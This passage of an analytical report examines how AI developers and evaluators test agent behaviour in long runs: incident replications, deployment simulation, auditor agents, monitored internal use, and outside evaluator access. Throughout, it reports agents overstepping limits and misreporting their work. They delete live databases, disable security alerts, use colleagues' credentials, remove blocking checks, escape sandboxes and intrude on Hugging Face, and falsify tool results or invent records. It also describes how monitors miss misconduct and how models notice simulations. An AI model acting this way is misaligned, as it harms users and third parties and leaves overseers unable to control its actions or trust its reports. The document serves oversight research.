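Case reports also lack a comparison group. If an agent deletes a database after ten hours, the report cannot show whether the agent would have done the same after ten minutes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a comparison by rebuilding 96 reported incidents offline. Each rebuilt incident had a control that differed only in the hazard the report had blamed. In one incident, a coding agent had deleted a company's live database, which was also used for development. Current models did the same in about half of the rebuilt runs, but never in 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database.

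Across all the replications, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. Running the whole set on a new model costs at most $47, or less than 50 cents per replication, so the runs are almost certainly short. Many reported failures therefore seem to depend more on a particular hazard than on a long run. However, incidents that take days to develop are harder to recreate this way, so the result does not show that they are rare. The original reports were also often unreliable. The researchers had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, usually changing a number, date or model name.

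Incidents that nobody noticed are the hardest gap to fill. thezvi points out that OpenAI learned of some escapes because the model announced that it had finished its work, and that a model escaping for other reasons might go undetected. People discovered the three July cases through a public post, unusual use of credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent that read a file it had no permission to open might leave none of these signs. The records can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had deliberately falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face incident, although all the cases it found were small and easy to spot.

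Developers could estimate how many incidents they miss by having two teams review the same runs separately. If one team found 20 incidents and the other found 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams would have found 25, so they would have missed about five. The true number would probably be higher, because incidents that are hard for one team to spot are usually hard for the other too.

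## How evaluators have tried to cover longer use

Evaluators can learn how an agent behaves after a day of work most directly by running it for a day, many times, with realistic obstacles. Such runs are slow to build and check, so developers have mostly looked for substitutes. They turn past failures into tests, restart recorded sessions partway through, use other agents to search for misconduct, and monitor the agents their own staff use. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

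### Tests built from past failures

When OpenAI explained why it had paused its long-running model, it wrote that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks and run lengths match those of real deployment. It turned the failures it had seen in internal use into adversarial tests, and found that progress on them led to safer behaviour in production. Every pre-deployment test needs this link between test results and behaviour in deployment, but OpenAI gives no figures for it and does not say how long the new test runs last.

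The obstacle in a test built from an incident is realistic because a real agent has already run into it. But these tests cover only problems that have already occurred. Nobody would have written a test about conflicting instructions from Slack and GitHub until a model had published something it shouldn't have. If the developer also trains the model on similar cases, a better score may mean only that the model has learned to handle that situation.

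OpenAI also trained the new model to remember instructions in long runs, and the model then stayed aligned for longer. This could make the hazard rise more slowly during a run, or not at all, which would make short tests more informative. But OpenAI does not report how much longer, or which instructions the model remembered better. In Gamage's experiment, most models kept following requirements while they increasingly broke prohibitions, so an average score for remembering instructions could hide the failures that matter most. A model also cannot remember a rule that compaction has removed, so training would need to teach it to write better summaries too.

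OpenAI tested its new monitoring by rerunning a small set of internal jobs in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model started a second coding agent with its usual restrictions switched off, although it didn't need to. In another, it searched other machines for a missing resource and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some that belonged to its user's colleagues. In a third, it ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out.

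"Low severity" fairly describes what happened in these cases. It is less convincing as a description of the model's tendencies, since two of the three actions did little harm only because they failed.

The replay also could not measure how well the safeguards catch failures that nobody had noticed before. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misconduct of the kinds its designers have seen and 30% of all other misconduct. A replay of known cases would suggest a detection rate of about 95%, but if half of the misconduct in real use were of other kinds, the monitor would catch only 62.5% of the total. The replay was imprecise even for known failures, because OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the original conditions and the model did not always misbehave in the same way again.

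### Restarting a recorded session

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, which tests a new model on ordinary work to find failures that nobody has thought of. The developer takes recent conversations with an existing model and removes identifying details. It picks a user message at random, deletes everything after it and has the new model write the next response. Graders look for misconduct in the responses. The share of responses with a given problem is the forecast of how often that problem will occur after release, which the developer can later check against real use.

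If an agent's behaviour changes after eight hours of work, an evaluator could save a great deal of time by loading a recording of those eight hours and testing only what the agent does next.

OpenAI first tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, forecasting how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a problem that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15. When the rate of a problem changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

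Overall, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better than that assumption mainly where rates had changed a lot. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

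Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased agent real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model invent the result of each tool call. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only connections to live services. It can also actually run some commands in the copied code.

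OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 recordings of its employees' work with coding agents based on GPT-5.4, to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same role. Another model then tried to tell the simulated work from the real work. It mistook simulated work for real in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all the extra information, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. Before OpenAI deployed GPT-5.5 internally, the forecasts indicated that it would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

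The published method always restarts at a user message, which limits its use as a test of long runs. A session with 30 user messages offers 30 places to start, and the last may come after hours of work. But an agent that works alone overnight receives only one message, at the beginning, so the simulator would have to generate the whole run. Evaluators can restart a run in the middle, as UK AISI did when it replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer from a compacted summary. It is convenient to restart just after a compaction because the agent's context is then short. OpenAI has not reported forecasts that start this way.

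Long turns are also rare in a random sample. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, as in Claude Code in early 2026, and each recording supplied one turn. The 120,000 recordings would then include about 120 turns that long. If the agent failed in none of them, evaluators could conclude only, by the rule of three, that it fails in at most 2.5% of such turns. The true number of long turns is probably higher, because OpenAI's employees are heavy users.

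The method misses rare failures even in short turns. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles ten million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen about 50 times a day.

### Another model's history and invented results

The new model continues a history that an older model wrote. To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The difference was modest. In an otherwise perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused more of the large errors, and the researchers think better engineering can fix many of those.

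That result comes from chat, where users write much of the history. In an agent's run, nearly all of the history is the agent's own actions and their results, so it probably matters more which model produced it. Menon and colleagues found that some models drifted from their goal after taking over from a weaker model that had already drifted. A careful older model could also leave a history that makes its successor look better than it is.

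A recording also lasts only as long as the older model's run. OpenAI's long-running model was unusual because it kept trying where earlier models gave up, so recordings of those models would have ended at the point where its new behaviour began.

The other weakness is that a model may notice the simulation. In chat, this problem nearly disappeared. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs in every group of conventional evaluations. But those chats didn't include coding agents, whose simulated tool results can contain inconsistencies that reveal a test. In its later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that newer models are better at spotting these inconsistencies. GPT-5.4 could not tell simulated agent work from real work, but it is much weaker than the models OpenAI now has to test. UK AISI had to leave GPT-6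 Astra out of its own replay because the model suspected a simulation too often.

Deployment simulation needs little manual work once the system exists, and a developer can widen its coverage by paying for more computing. For agents the computing is expensive, since one trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls and the simulator has to answer each one. The method also needs private data. OpenAI tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute for outside evaluators to use. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. That is surprisingly good for chat, but WildChat consists of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it's no use for testing what an agent does after hours of work.

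### Agents that search for failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary work. OpenAI looks for these with auditor agents, which receive large amounts of computing power to find ways to make another model misbehave. An auditor can change the task or the environment, watch what the model does, and adapt its next attempt. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing records to replace missing ones without telling the user. When an auditor finds a failure that existing tests would have missed, OpenAI confirms it and builds a fixed test from it.

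Auditors could be particularly useful for studying long runs because they can recreate the conditions of a late stage without running the model for hours first. An auditor could give a model a nearly finished project, a summary that omits a restriction, and an obstacle that threatens the whole job. It is unclear whether OpenAI's auditors do this. OpenAI describes their computing budget as considerable, but that budget could cover either thousands of five-minute attempts or a few dozen that last all day.

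If an auditor finds one failure in 10,000 attempts, that doesn't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary work, because the auditor designed each attempt to provoke misconduct and learned from the ones before it. A search that finds nothing is better evidence than the same number of ordinary clean runs, if the auditor has shown it can find failures of that kind in other models.

By August 2025, Anthropic was using related tests. VentureBeat quotes the company describing them as simulated high-stakes situations that often involve "long, many-turn interactions" and are likely to catch behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing would miss. But a conversation with many turns can still last only a short time. UK AISI's 100 simulated hacking scenarios had a similar purpose but started from a failure that the institute had already seen. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro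 relied on what the model was unable to do, so the company had less need to look for what the model might choose to do.

### What monitored use adds

Employees' own use of agents gives developers a large supply of long, realistic runs. The files, tools and obstacles are real, so nobody has to invent a history, and the agent has no fake details to notice. Monitoring this use has revealed failures that would be hard to invent. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security alerts and disabled them.

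Rare failures may take a long time to appear. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 45.6 hours of agent work a day. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers who use agents this much, and an agent commits a serious failure once in 100,000 hours of work. The developer would need about 300,000 agent-hours, or 66 days of use, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the failure occurs at that rate only after an agent has been working for 12 hours, and only 1% of agent-hours come that late in a run, the developer would need about 18 years for the same chance.

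Several quiet weeks, like those OpenAI reported after restoring access to its long-running model, are therefore weak evidence about failures that appear late in a run. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI also published how many hours its agents spent at each stage of their runs.

OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misconduct, which would leave it out of the record. It also acknowledges that internal use reflects the habits of its researchers, so the results may not apply to customers. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from learning what the agent would have done next.

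OpenAI has tested its expanded monitoring on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that in this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay suggests that some long incidents are easier to stop than short ones because the worst part comes late, whereas an alert after 30 minutes would be too late to stop an agent from deleting a database in a single step.

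A live case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI could not have built the system with that case in mind. During training, a model exploited an error in a network's configuration to reach the open internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. This is only one case, and nobody can count the escapes the system missed. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found several.

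Monitoring at this level is expensive. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work, cost a great deal, and greatly delayed its research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer so that it could first gather evidence from smaller runs.

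### Learning from failures after they happen

OpenAI concludes from its paused model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It recommends iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a model to a few users, watches it closely, pauses it if something goes wrong and widens access once the problem is fixed. This worked reasonably well for the paused model, since the best-known failure did little harm.

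This method finds a failure only after somebody has been exposed to it. OpenAI could not take back the results its model had published without permission, and the people exposed in the Hugging Face incident had never agreed to take part in a test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

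Limiting a model's release does not limit all of this exposure. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion, so a rule that covered only models intended for public release would not have applied to it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public can use them.

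How much weight the objection deserves depends on the failure. If an agent sometimes posts a file in the wrong place, a developer can learn from the first few cases with acceptable harm. If it might do something irreversible and very harmful, even one case is unacceptable. OpenAI acknowledges in its post on measuring alignment that some failures are too consequential to risk in deployment, and gives this as one reason for using auditor agents. Iterative deployment is therefore a good way to find common, recoverable failures in long runs, but it cannot justify longer runs when the main worry is a rare disaster.

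A developer can reduce the exposure by increasing run length in stages, just as it does with the number of users. It might allow runs of two hours at first, then eight, then 24, raising the limit only after enough runs at the current one have finished without problems. The developer would still have to let agents reach the ninth hour to learn how they behave then, but few would run that long before someone had checked their behavior.

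### What outside evaluators can see

Almost everything the public knows about long internal runs comes from the companies that carried them out. Outside evaluators could check these accounts if they could read records of the runs, but earlier arrangements gave them access to models instead. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 their tests covered long-horizon autonomy, among other risks. Evaluators with access to a model can find out how it behaves on their own tasks, but not what it has done during weeks of use inside the company.

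METR began to address this with a broader review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the review to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Repeating it is useful because the risk can grow after release as users give agents longer jobs.

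The arrangements announced in October and November go further. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

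OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

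| Evaluator | Length of the engagement | Records of agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | not stated | internal systems, but no customer data |
| METR at OpenAI | not stated | samples of training and evaluation runs from one large training run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | four months | training and test records and flagged behaviour, with internal use to follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | results of alignment tests |
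| Goodfire at OpenAI | not stated | training runs, through the model's internal activity |

METR's staff at Anthropic seem best placed to read records of long internal runs, since people who assess risk there can presumably see them. No public description of the staff's access mentions such records specifically. In late October, METR also completed a separate 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data to study how fast the company's models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the material reviewed as training data, computing, results from unreleased models and staff interviews, so the review is not evidence about how agents behave in long runs.

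At OpenAI, Apollo's assignment comes closest to covering longer use. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. To test that claim properly, it would need to read a good sample of long runs, including ones that no monitor flagged. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. METR can sample complete runs from training and evaluations, and some of these may be long, as some were before the Hugging Face incident. Transluce could find out how long OpenAI's alignment tests last, which is a simpler question but matters just as much here.

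Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors study. thezvi welcomes the work but notes that the engagements are short, that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and that no assessor will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. These complaints are reasonable, but Apollo secured some useful protections. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when a redaction has weakened the public evidence for its conclusions.

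Even an evaluator with complete access would struggle to read everything. A run that adds three million tokens contains roughly 2.25 million words, which would take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They gave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the investigators said the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Outside inspection of long runs will therefore depend on how well evaluators choose what to read, and on AI tools they can't yet fully trust.

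### Rules on how long a test must last

It is not clear that any law or developer's safety framework sets a minimum length for behaviour tests, or stops anyone from running an agent for longer than its developer has tested. OpenAI sensibly holds that tests should match the length of real runs, but it does not specify a number of hours. When the company restored access to its long-running model, it described limited access, new tests and closer monitoring, but did not mention a cap on how long the model could work.

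Internal use may be the least regulated kind of use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the framework Anthropic wrote for regulatory compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, that framework would not limit how long Anthropic's staff may leave an agent running.

A rule that sets a minimum test length would be easy to write, but evaluators could meet it without learning much. For example, an agent could spend a 20-hour test waiting for a program to finish and make few decisions. A useful rule would have to set a minimum number of steps or tokens as well as hours, require at least as many compactions as the agent will go through in use, and require obstacles late in the run.

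Limiting use to tested lengths would be simpler to enforce, because the scaffold can stop an agent after a set number of steps. A user could immediately start another run with the same files, and mistakes from the earlier run might carry over. But the user would have to give the instructions again, which would restore any rule that compaction had removed, if the user remembered to include it.
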